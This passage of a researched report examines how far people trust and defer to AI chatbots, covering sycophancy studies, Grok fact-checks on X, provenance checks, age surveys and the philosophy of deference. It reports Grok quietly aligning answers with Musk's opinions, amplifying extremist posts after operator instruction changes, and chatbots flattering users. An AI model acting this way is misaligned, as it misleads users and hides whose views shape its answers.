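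Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng's participants preferred the flattering one. The two results are compatible if people dislike both condemnation and more praise than they usually get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models. The standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic.

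These findings should reduce concern that chatbots generally make people's decisions more extreme, at least after a few minutes' conversation. They are less reassuring about personal conflicts, because people have little to feel defensive about when dividing $3 with a stranger.

Conlon and Schwardmann's findings also concern only the user who had the conversation. If that user pastes the chatbot's arguments into a dispute, other readers see a selection that favours one side, and may not know that the user had told the chatbot which side to favour. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test how such readers respond.

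### When the owner changes the instructions

Grok is the best-known example of a chatbot whose operator steers its answers, because it replies publicly on X, where outsiders can notice when its answers suddenly change.

In February 2025, Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made in the early hours of that day (The Decoder, 2025). The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies (quoted in IT-Online).

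xAI did not identify the person responsible. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock, and undertook to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on changes.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and said that a software update had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. These encouraged Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending politically correct people. As a result, its replies could echo and amplify extremist views that users had posted.

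xAI acknowledged a different problem in the same month. When users asked the new Grok 4 model for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. By the company's account, the model did this because it had identified itself as an xAI product, and not because anyone had told it to consult Musk. Some users discovered the searches in the displayed record of the model's work. Someone who read only the final answer would have had no sign that it followed Musk's opinion.

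The May incident was easy to notice because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa would have attracted much less attention, so the known cases probably underrepresent subtle changes. Publishing system prompts makes such changes easier to find, but readers have to trust that the published prompts are the ones xAI uses. The prompts also don't show how xAI trained the model.

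### Fact-checkers with a political slant

An operator can steer answers less visibly by choosing which sources the chatbot searches. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning ideology. The other did the same for the right. Both also cited fact-checking organisations where possible, and began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

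The 705 American participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used each of the two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight. The researchers indicated each chatbot's slant only indirectly, by listing examples of the outlets it used and colouring its citations blue or red. Most participants recognised the slant. The table shows the average change in trust.

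| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict increased it. People were harder to convince that a false headline was true, but a wrong verdict still increased their trust in it.

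The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference. In the first study, people gained less trust in a true but politically unwelcome headline if the chatbot also seemed far from their own position, but false headlines showed no such pattern. People apparently prefer a fact-checker that shares their politics, though they will often believe one that doesn't. When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

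He and colleagues suggest that the machine heuristic may explain this, although they did not compare the chatbots with partisan human fact-checkers. The chatbots also gave correct verdicts 80–91% of the time, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true, so participants may have been responding sensibly to good evidence. The experiment measured trust in single headlines, so it would not have detected the effect of a chatbot that gave correct verdicts but stressed facts favouring one party.

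### Asking a chatbot in public

Fact-checking by chatbot is already common on X, where people can tag the chatbots Grok or Perplexity in a reply and ask whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

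Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the version on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed among themselves. A report of what Grok said is therefore incomplete evidence even about Grok, because the answer depends on which version someone asked and how xAI had set it up.

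When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, or about one post in seven, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so two people on opposite sides of an argument could each have cited an AI in their support.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants were told which model wrote each check, their responses to Grok split by party, but their responses to Perplexity did not. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks on X, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Citing Grok may therefore give a speaker more authority with some of the audience and less with others.

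Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, found that people who used Grok to correct others attracted less personal hostility than people who made the correction themselves. This is an association, and the two groups may differ in other ways. But it suggests a motive for attributing a view to an AI, even if doing so does not make the view more credible.

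Most exchanges with Grok are less combative. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classified 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Users wanted to verify something in 17.8% of them, and to challenge a view or find support for one in 12.5%. About 80% of requests came in replies to existing posts, so people often asked in front of others, but Grok's answers usually reached few people besides the user who asked.

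Public use, unlike private use, also produces a record of repeated attempts. In June 2025, during the Israel-Iran fighting, someone posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport and challenged others to verify it with Grok. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times and received 312 replies. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* found that the replies sometimes contradicted each other within the same minute. Before X displayed a correction written by other users, 31% of replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

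If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, someone who asked three times would have had a 1 − 0.69<sup>3</sup>, or about 67%, chance of getting at least one confirmation. They could then have posted a screenshot of that genuine Grok reply, and readers who saw only the screenshot would not have known about the contradictory answers visible in the original thread.

The correction came from Community Notes, a system in which X users write and rate notes on misleading posts. Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that participation in Community Notes fell below its expected level in the three months after Grok's launch. If Grok caused the drop, some users were replacing a check that depends on many contributors with one that a single company controls. The DFRLab case suggests that lower participation could also make Grok less accurate,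 because its replies improved once it could cite the note.

Chatbots can also lead people to dismiss genuine evidence. In June 2025 the *San Francisco Chronicle* published photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, where they had been sent during protests over immigration raids. When users asked Grok and ChatGPT about the photographs, both chatbots wrongly connected them with Afghanistan. People then cited these answers to accuse California's governor, who had shared the photographs, of spreading fakes.

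Grok later corrected itself, but Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* quotes a user who still insisted two days later that the photographs were from Afghanistan, and added that Grok was "full of it". This user had accepted Grok's original verdict and dismissed the chatbot only when the verdict changed. One comment can't show how common this is, but some people who cite an AI may be looking for support more than guidance.

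### What provenance checks can establish

Provenance is evidence of where a text came from, including which model produced it and under what instructions. Li's analysis of posting times on Moltbook shows that a text's origin is hard to infer from outside. Several methods could provide direct evidence of it.

The simplest way to check a chatbot quote is through a shared conversation link. Users of major chatbots can publish a conversation as a page on the company's website. The page shows that the company's system holds the text, which is much better evidence than a screenshot.

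A company could also attach a digital signature to every answer. Its software would condense the answer, and any other details the company chose, into a short code and sign that code with a secret key. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key, and the check would fail if someone had changed even one word.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text itself. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the software makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one of them. Human writing should use words from that group about half the time, or about 100 times in a 200-word text. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a 20-word text, the same proportion (13 or more words) would occur by chance about 13% of the time. A watermark therefore cannot authenticate an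 answer as short as "Elon Musk."

Teachers who want to detect AI-written essays need a watermark that students cannot easily remove, but readers who treat a watermark as evidence that an opinion came from an AI need one that people cannot forge. People without the secret key should only be able to produce text with the mark by having the watermarked model generate it. If they could add the mark to their own writing, false AI attribution would be more convincing. A missing watermark proves little, because the text may come from a model that doesn't use one or may have lost the mark in editing.

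The most demanding method is a cryptographic proof that a particular model ran. The company first publishes a code that commits it to one set of model parameters. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the model with those parameters produced this output from a given input. Readers can check the proof without seeing the parameters. Unlike a signature, the proof would expose a company that secretly substituted another model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, which makes this method expensive for large models. A cheaper alternative uses secure computer chips to certify which program ran, but readers then have to trust the chips' manufacturer.

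| Check | What it shows about the model | What it shows about the instructions | What it shows about discarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared link | The text came from this company's product; the company may name the model | The user's messages in that conversation, but usually not the system prompt or the user's saved preferences | Nothing about other conversations, and usually nothing about answers the user replaced |
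| Signed output | The company vouches for the model it names | Only what the company included in the signed record | Nothing, unless the company also records and discloses every attempt |
| Watermark | The text probably came from a model that uses this key | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cryptographic proof | This exact model produced the output | Which input the model received, if the proof covers all of it and the company reveals it | Nothing, unless the company also records and discloses every attempt |

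Discarded attempts are the hardest to expose. A company could number each user's attempts and include the number in the signature, so that readers would know how many came before. But the user could get around this by opening another account or using a rival's chatbot. It would be more reliable for the user to announce the question, the model and the number of attempts beforehand, then publish every answer. Few people would do this during a quarrel, though it would work in a formal debate.

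An answer can pass all these checks and still carry someone else's view. Suppose a landlords' association offers tenants free advice through a chatbot built on a well-known model, and uses the system prompt to instruct the model to emphasise the landlord's rights whenever the law is unclear. A tenant asks about a withheld deposit, and the chatbot advises dropping the claim. The answer has a valid signature and watermark, a cryptographic proof confirms that the well-known model generated it, and the tenant made only one attempt. It still favours the landlord because of the association's instruction.

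If the proof covers the system prompt without revealing it, the tenant could confirm that everyone received advice under the same prompt but would not know what it said. Publishing the prompt would expose the association's influence, but not any slant the developer introduced in training.

Even full disclosure of the prompt and training would not reveal what a user had left out. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord might ask an ordinary chatbot a neutral question, describe how carefully they cleaned the flat, omit the hole they made in the wall, and share a link to the whole conversation. The landlord could verify that the model wrote every word of its answer, but the conversation would not mention the hole. The landlord would learn more by describing the dispute to the same model from the other side. If its answer then favoured the landlord, both of them would know that the verdict depended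 on who described the dispute.

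## Will younger and future generations defer more to AI?

Younger adults trust AI more than older adults do, at least in the UK. In April 2026, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, about tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* gives the results by age.

| Age | Trust AI "completely" or "a lot" to provide accurate information | Consider AI a reliable source of financial information or advice |
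|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 29% | 30% |
| 25–34 | 29% | 37% |
| 35–44 | 27% | 35% |
| 45–54 | 20% | 29% |
| 55–64 | 15% | 21% |
| 65–74 | 7% | 13% |
| 75 and over | 4% | 12% |

These figures don't show that the whole population will trust AI as much as 20-year-olds do now once today's young people have replaced today's old. That would follow only if young people kept their present attitudes for life and older people never changed theirs, and a single survey can't show either.

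### Age, the moment and the generation

An age effect is a change people go through as they get older. For example, Public First's *Trust in adults is high, especially among younger teenagers* reports that trust in parents drops considerably as teenagers age. A 16-year-old may therefore prefer a chatbot's answer to a parent's simply because of their age.

A period effect comes from events at a particular time, such as a chatbot scandal, and can influence people of any age. A generation effect, which researchers often call a cohort effect, is a lasting difference between people born at different times. People who had chatbots at school might differ in this way from people who did not.

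A period effect could produce a gap between young and old if it reached the young first, as AI seems to be doing. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults used chatbots and most non-users were 50 or older. In the FCA's survey, 28% of people who had used AI placed a lot of trust or complete trust in its accuracy, compared with 19% of all respondents. Some older people may therefore trust AI more once they try it, although people who already trust it are also more likely to try it.

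Suppose that 60% of 20-year-olds and 30% of 50-year-olds trust AI in 2026, and researchers ask the same people again in 2036. The table shows what they would find for each of the three explanations if it were the only true one.

| Reason for the gap | People born in 2006, now 30 | People born in 1976, now 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Age: trust falls by one percentage point with each year of life | 50% | 20% |
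| Generation: people keep the attitudes they had | 60% | 30% |
| The moment: AI reached the young first and older people catch up | 60% | 60% |

These explanations have very different consequences for society. If the gap reflects age, each new generation starts out trusting and becomes sceptical as it ages, so overall trust stays about the same as long as the mix of ages does. If it reflects the generation, trust rises slowly over decades as older people die. If it reflects current circumstances, trust could rise within a few years, but it could also fall quickly if young people lost their enthusiasm.

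Asking the same people twice helps, but it doesn't fully separate the explanations. A ten-point fall in both groups could be an age effect. It could also mean that the generations differ permanently and that everyone lost ten points of trust over the decade. This ambiguity is mathematical. Suppose that trust depends on all three influences:

trust = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *g* × birth year

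Age equals the survey year minus the birth year, so adding the same number to *a* and *g* and subtracting it from *p* leaves the predictions unchanged. More data of the same kind cannot determine which set of numbers is right.

To separate generational differences from changes that affect everyone at once, researchers need patterns that a steady trend would not produce. A sudden drop in deference at every age in one year would suggest that something happening at the time caused it. A sharp, lasting difference between people born a few years apart, where only the younger group had chatbots at school, would suggest a generational effect. Better evidence would come from comparing people of the same age in the same year who had different amounts of AI in childhood, ideally because a lottery decided which schools got it first.

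Few surveys have asked the same question for long, but the polling company Survation's survey of UK teenagers is an exception. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that 51% of 2,087 teenagers had used AI for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023. Ageing cannot explain the rise, because both surveys covered teenagers. The spread of chatbots across age groups probably explains most of it, since American adults' use also rose, from 33% to 49% in two years. But these figures measure use, and people can use a chatbot constantly without deferring to it.

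In the FCA's figures, 18- to 24-year-olds had the same level of trust in AI's accuracy as 25- to 34-year-olds, and were less likely to find AI reliable on financial matters. The younger group were between 14 and 21 when ChatGPT appeared, while the older group were already adults. This suggests that meeting chatbots in adolescence does not make people more trusting, but the evidence is weak because the groups also differ in how much they deal with money. No adult in any current survey has had chatbots since early childhood, so nobody has yet observed the generation that the forecast is about.

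### What young people told pollsters in 2026

In August 2026 the research company Public First surveyed more than 4,000 people aged 11 to 24 in England for a report by the historian Anthony Seldon and the investor Tim Bunting. Of those surveyed, 47% trusted AI over a human to check a fact, according to BriefTea's *47% of England's youth trust AI more than humans for facts*. Black Country Radio's *Nearly half of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking* reports that young men were even more likely to do so.

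As in the experiments on advice, the answer depends on which human a respondent has in mind, perhaps a classmate or a history teacher. In Public First's earlier research, teenagers asked how they would check a story often said "ask a teacher" or "ask my parents". The two results come from different questions, so they don't show that young people have switched from adults to AI. The 2026 survey also had no older respondents, so it cannot show that the young are unusual. Seldon and Bunting argue that schools should adopt AI faster. Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents thought they were better at using AI than their teachers. Pupils who think this have little reason to ask a teacher to check what a chatbot tells them.

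A separate FCA survey in July 2026 covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. It also reports that 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, which is close to a stated willingness to defer. However, 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate and 86% said they understood the need to check its sources, so some people must have endorsed both checking and relying on AI alone.

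Estimates of young British adults' trust in AI vary with a survey's wording and sample. In the FCA's surveys, 29% trust AI's accuracy completely or a lot, while 56% trust AI tools in a general sense. OnePoll's *Trust, Truth and the Algorithm*, which also measured general trust, found it among 65% of Generation Z, compared with 44% of all 5,020 adults surveyed.

Young Americans seem much more hostile when asked about the people who run AI companies. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes a poll by the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab, in which 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 said whether they trusted nine prominent technology figures to act responsibly on AI. Distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. Nearly half (45%) expected AI to harm their careers, and 10% expected it to help. These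 percentages come from one poll, so they show a high level of distrust but not the growth that TechRadar reports. They also don't measure trust in AI's answers, and a student who dislikes Sam Altman and fears unemployment can still accept what ChatGPT tells them about history.

Google surveyed more than 6,000 UK teenagers and published the results in November 2026. Two-thirds said they used AI at least a couple of times a week, 77% said they always or often considered whether they could trust what they found online, and over 80% said they would turn to their parents about problems such as cyberbullying (Rojas, 2026, *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*). Google sells AI products and benefits when young users appear careful. The trust question also covered everything online, not just AI, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

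Reports of specific behaviour are more useful. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, includes a 2026 survey of 1,000 British university students. Most had noticed problems in AI output, but fewer than half regularly checked it, according to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026). In its April survey, the FCA asked people who had used AI to shop for financial products what they did next. Depending on the product, 62–80% compared the advice with other information, and 14–25% followed the AI's suggestion. Respondents were of all ages and could choose more than one answer, but the results suggest that outright deference is uncommon when money is involved.

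### Speaking freely is not trusting

Knight Foundation's *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026), a study with the polling company Ipsos, found that 48% of the high school students who used chatbots felt freer speaking to them than to people in their lives. The figure excludes students who don't use chatbots, and it measures how openly people talk, not whose judgement they accept. In October 2026 the technologist Ben Werdmuller linked to the study in a blog post that explained the figure correctly but was headlined *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026).

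Confiding in an AI does not necessarily mean deferring to it. A teenager might tell a chatbot about a crush because it will not gossip, then ignore its advice. The same teenager might be embarrassed to describe a rash to a doctor but still follow the doctor's instructions. Werdmuller reports that young people held back with others for fear of judgement. KQ2's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* gives a similar example, in which a student told Alison Lee, a researcher at the nonprofit Rithm Project, that nobody dances at prom any more because someone might film them and post it on Instagram.

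Feeling free to talk to a chatbot could still lead teenagers to defer to it later. Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026) describes a survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which 29% of minors had turned to chatbots for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic. Rojas cites research by the charity Childnet in which 14% of teenagers had used AI to discuss things they could not talk about with anyone else. Teenagers have no human advice to weigh against the chatbot's on those subjects, so they may follow it even if they trust it only moderately.

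### Would voters let a chatbot choose?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). That figure includes people who wanted a summary of a proposal as well as people who wanted to know how to vote, so the share who deferred must be smaller. Use of chatbots for news is also fairly low. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' experiences with news from AI chatbots and search summaries*, three-quarters of adults said they never got news from chatbots.

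Voters who relied on chatbots for practical information risked getting wrong answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

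People can look up the correct answers to such questions, but there is no correct choice of candidate to look up, so a chatbot's influence on that choice would be harder to notice.

In surveys, far more people rate AI's judgement highly than would let it decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public views of AI, consulted more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports that 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives could. Almost 40% thought an AI system would weigh their interests more fairly than a person in a decision about daily life, and about 31% thought the person would be fairer, but only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the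 decision.

The 58% partly reflects a low opinion of politicians, since family doctors and public research institutions ranked above AI. The 3.7% probably understates how far people might defer, because a voter who follows a chatbot's recommendation still marks the ballot and might sincerely deny letting AI choose. An experiment to measure this deference would have to give voters different recommendations at random and record how they voted, at least in a simulated election.

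The youngest voters may be wary of AI in politics. As the British government moved to lower the voting age, Full Fact's *Six in ten young people fear false claims and AI content* reported that most young people worried that false claims and AI content could mislead voters, and 75% wanted schools to do more to teach them to evaluate political information. But people often think that others are easier to mislead than they are, so someone who worries about voters in general may not be cautious about a chatbot they like.

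### What could increase deference

People favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. In the pooled experiments, aversion to AI has also faded over time. If capability is the main influence, deference should rise at all ages, starting with tasks where AI is visibly better. Much of this deference would be reasonable, and it should depend on accuracy, with people abandoning a model when a better one appears.

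Young people may come to defer to AI out of habit. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information and 54% for help with schoolwork. Someone who has accepted many adequate answers may not think to question the next one. If habit matters most, deference should increase more with years of use than with model quality, and should spread from trivial questions to important ones. It should also continue after people discover errors, as it seems to among the students who notice mistakes but do not regularly check answers.

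Younger people may defer more to AI because they get less practice at judging without it. Essays and arguments with friends give people practice at weighing evidence. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that American teenagers know AI can threaten their learning but use it for schoolwork anyway. This explanation predicts a lasting difference between generations. People who handed over much of their schoolwork should defer more as adults, judge worse when AI is unavailable and find it harder to reject bad advice. A survey of current habits can't establish any of this, because students who were already weaker may use AI more. Researchers would have to follow pupils for years, starting before they had much access to AI.

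In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that people who lose faith in human advisers rely instead on AI, which seems more competent or neutral. They call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia, with an average age of 19, a list of 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented, whether they were attractive, or what to do about a desire for revenge. For each one, the students chose whether to consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

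Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas found that students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. In a group of nine situations that included historical questions and recipes, they chose AI 74% of the time, but they generally preferred humans for social and moral matters. The researchers then examined three situations in which most students chose AI, and found that those who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

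The evidence for deferred trust is weak. The statistical models barely distinguished students who would choose AI from those who wouldn't, scoring 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their predictions were correct 61–71% of the time, whereas guessing "AI" every time would have been correct 74% of the time on average across the nine situations. The design also produced part of the result, because a student who distrusted priests, peers and adults had only machines left to choose. And a correlation measured at one time cannot show that students lost trust in people before they turned to AI.

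If distrust of human authorities leads people to defer to AI, deference should grow fastest among people who distrust doctors, teachers or officials, and in countries where such distrust is spreading. It should also shrink if trust in those authorities recovers, even if AI stays the same.

### What could hold it back

People who learn that a chatbot was wrong rely on it less, though many still follow it. Deference will therefore probably stay lower on questions where mistakes are quickly discovered, such as train times, than on moral or political questions, where they rarely are. But as accuracy improves, users who see an error every few months instead of every day may stop checking and miss the next one.

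**Distrust of AI companies.** Three in five Britons are not fans of the largest AI companies, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026). The political scientist Sam Abrams argues in *The kids are right about AI* (2026) that young people use AI the most and are also the most opposed to it. So far, dislike of the companies seems fairly separate from how much people use and trust their products. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns, and the Collective Intelligence Project reports that people trust the tools while distrusting the companies behind them. Distrust may matter more on subjects where a company has an obvious interest, such as whether governments should regulate AI.

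ChatGPT became less persuasive when people read that it favoured the opposing party, and responses to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines. If models acquire political reputations, as newspapers have, people would defer to the model on their own side and dismiss the other, so overall deference on politics may not fall much. A speaker who cited an AI would then persuade mainly those who already agreed. The clearest sign of this would be supporters of different parties increasingly using and believing different chatbots.

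### A forecast by subject

The forces will probably not affect every kind of question equally. Even children seem to distinguish facts from personal matters. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite research in which older children increasingly trusted voice assistants for facts but humans for personal information. They also cite a finding that preschoolers were more willing to trust an inaccurate human than an inaccurate device.

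The forecasts below are for the mid-2030s and assume that AI keeps getting more accurate and stays cheap, and that no scandal drives large numbers of people away from it. The thresholds are judgements, chosen so that a later survey or experiment could clearly contradict the forecasts.

| Subject | Forecast | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and calculations | Most people of all ages accept AI answers without checking, and the gap between young and old shrinks | People give AI less weight than an equally accurate human, or older people still trust it far less after years of regular use |
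| Health and money | People usually ask AI first, but most still consult another source before a major decision | Most users follow AI's suggestion on major decisions, and fewer than half compare it with anything else |
| Personal and moral questions | People consult AI often but follow it mainly when it supports what they already want | People change their plans about as often when AI opposes them as they keep them when it agrees |
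| Politics and voting | Many people learn about candidates from AI, few would let it choose, and trust in each model divides by party | More than a fifth of voters would let AI choose, or voters often follow its recommendations against their own party |

The forecast of greater deference to AI is most secure for factual questions, because capability, habit and convenience all encourage it. Age differences should shrink as older people gain experience with AI and as people who already use it grow older. Older readers reacted less favourably to AI labels in the 2024 experiment on policy messages, but that difference may fade for the same reasons.

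Deference on health and money is harder to predict because it depends on whether people can get human help as well as on their attitudes. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports that 36% of UK investors aged 18 to 34 used AI to support their choices, compared with 5% of those over 55, although 40% of all investors still used a professional adviser. People who can't afford an adviser may rely on AI alone, even if they would trust a human more. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that many people treated AI answers in search results as a first pass and checked them elsewhere, especially for health or politics. If checking nearly always confirms the AI's answer, fewer people may keep doing it.

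The forecast for politics could fail most suddenly. It depends on people continuing to see models as partisan or to value making their own choice, and both could change if one model gained a reputation for fairness across parties. That model's endorsement would then be valuable enough to give people a reason to forge it convincingly.

These forecasts could all come true even if people who grow up with AI are not unusually deferential. A generation effect would be likely if people who had used chatbots since early childhood gave AI advice much more weight than people born five or ten years earlier did at the same age, and if older people tested in the same years had not changed by a similar amount. The evidence would be stronger if a lottery decided which schools received AI early, and their pupils also followed more wrong AI advice as adults than pupils whose schools received it late.

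## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI?

Whether it would be a mistake for people to defer more to AI depends on how good its judgement is and what they give up by following it. Philosophers studied the same problem with human experts long before chatbots.

### Replacing one's own judgement

In the 1980s the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's decision should replace the reasons a person would otherwise have acted on, rather than be added to them. For example, two neighbours who take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator gain nothing if each then acts on their own view of who was right. Linda Zagzebski later applied the idea to belief. On this view, called preemption, someone who recognises that a source is more reliable than their own reasoning should adopt its judgement and stop relying on their own reasons for or against it.

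The main argument for preemption is that mixing in one's own less reliable judgement makes the result worse. Lange (2025) calls this the track-record argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Suppose a patient is right about 60% of yes-or-no medical questions and a doctor about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the doctor will be right on 36% of questions and only the patient on 6%, so they will disagree on 42%. A patient who always follows the doctor will be right 90% of the time, but one who sticks to their own view in a random half of the disagreements will be right only 75%.

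This supports following the doctor's verdict, but the patient needn't discard their own view. The doctor is right in six out of seven disagreements, so a patient who weighed both opinions correctly would side with the doctor every time. Their own view would still affect their confidence in the verdict, which should be about 86% when the two disagree and 93% when they agree. The patient's own reasons matter more if they include something the doctor doesn't know, such as an allergy.

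Critics of preemption have long pointed out that authorities can miss such things. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI, because users impressed by its record may assume it has already considered whatever they know. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that users may be less impressed once they see the AI make a mistake, but many mistakes stay hidden.

Preemption can also trap people who have chosen the wrong authority. A cult member who has replaced their own reasons with the leader's judgement has few ways left to notice that the leader is a fraud. Deferring even to a good authority can leave people understanding less. Suppose a tenant has worked out from the lease that the landlord must return the deposit, and a lawyer then agrees. If the tenant now believes it only because the lawyer does, they have replaced an argument they could explain with one they can't. Lange adds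 that many AI systems give a verdict without reasons. Chatbots do give reasons, though these may not be what produced the answer.

Lange therefore proposes that people treat the output of a proven AI as a strong reason to be weighed with their own. In practice, users would follow it by default but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
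- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than Lange suggests, because in all other cases the user defers. But the exceptions would come up often with chatbots, because they sometimes contradict one another, as Grok and Perplexity did on X. Lange thinks that few current systems qualify for deference, and that the closest to qualifying are specialised ones, such as medical imaging programs that have passed rigorous clinical tests.

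### Can a chatbot be an authority?

Philosophers usually define an authority as someone with superior knowledge who passes it on through testimony, and most think that testimony requires an intention to communicate. This definition would exclude current AI systems if they have no intentions, as many philosophers assume. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has revised it to include them. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald starts from the observation that people already defer to some sources that have no beliefs or give no testimony. Hauswald counts a source as an authority when it is better placed than its user to provide reliable knowledge.

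Others object to comparing AI with experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that accurate predictions do not make an AI an expert, because expertise also requires understanding. In reply to a similar objection, Majszak and Sartori (2026) suggest in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell doubts that revising definitions helps much and prefers to treat AI as if it were a human witness and see where the comparison fails.

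Chatbot users need some way to judge whether an answer is likely to be right. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) considers five methods that people use to judge claims they find online, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them to some extent.

| Method | Why it normally helps | Problem with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: prefer established sources | They usually know the subject and care about being right | A chatbot has no concern for truth |
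| Style: prefer text that sounds expert | People who learn a field's language usually learn some of its content | A chatbot can produce the style without the content |
| Plausibility: ask whether the claim makes sense | A sincere, plausible claim is often worth believing | Users can reject absurd answers, but a plausible one may be a guess |
| Calibration: test the source on what you know | Its knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where yours does | Good answers on one topic are a poor guide to the next |
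| Sampling: consult several sources | Independent sources seldom make the same mistake | Asking one chatbot again, or asking several, adds little |

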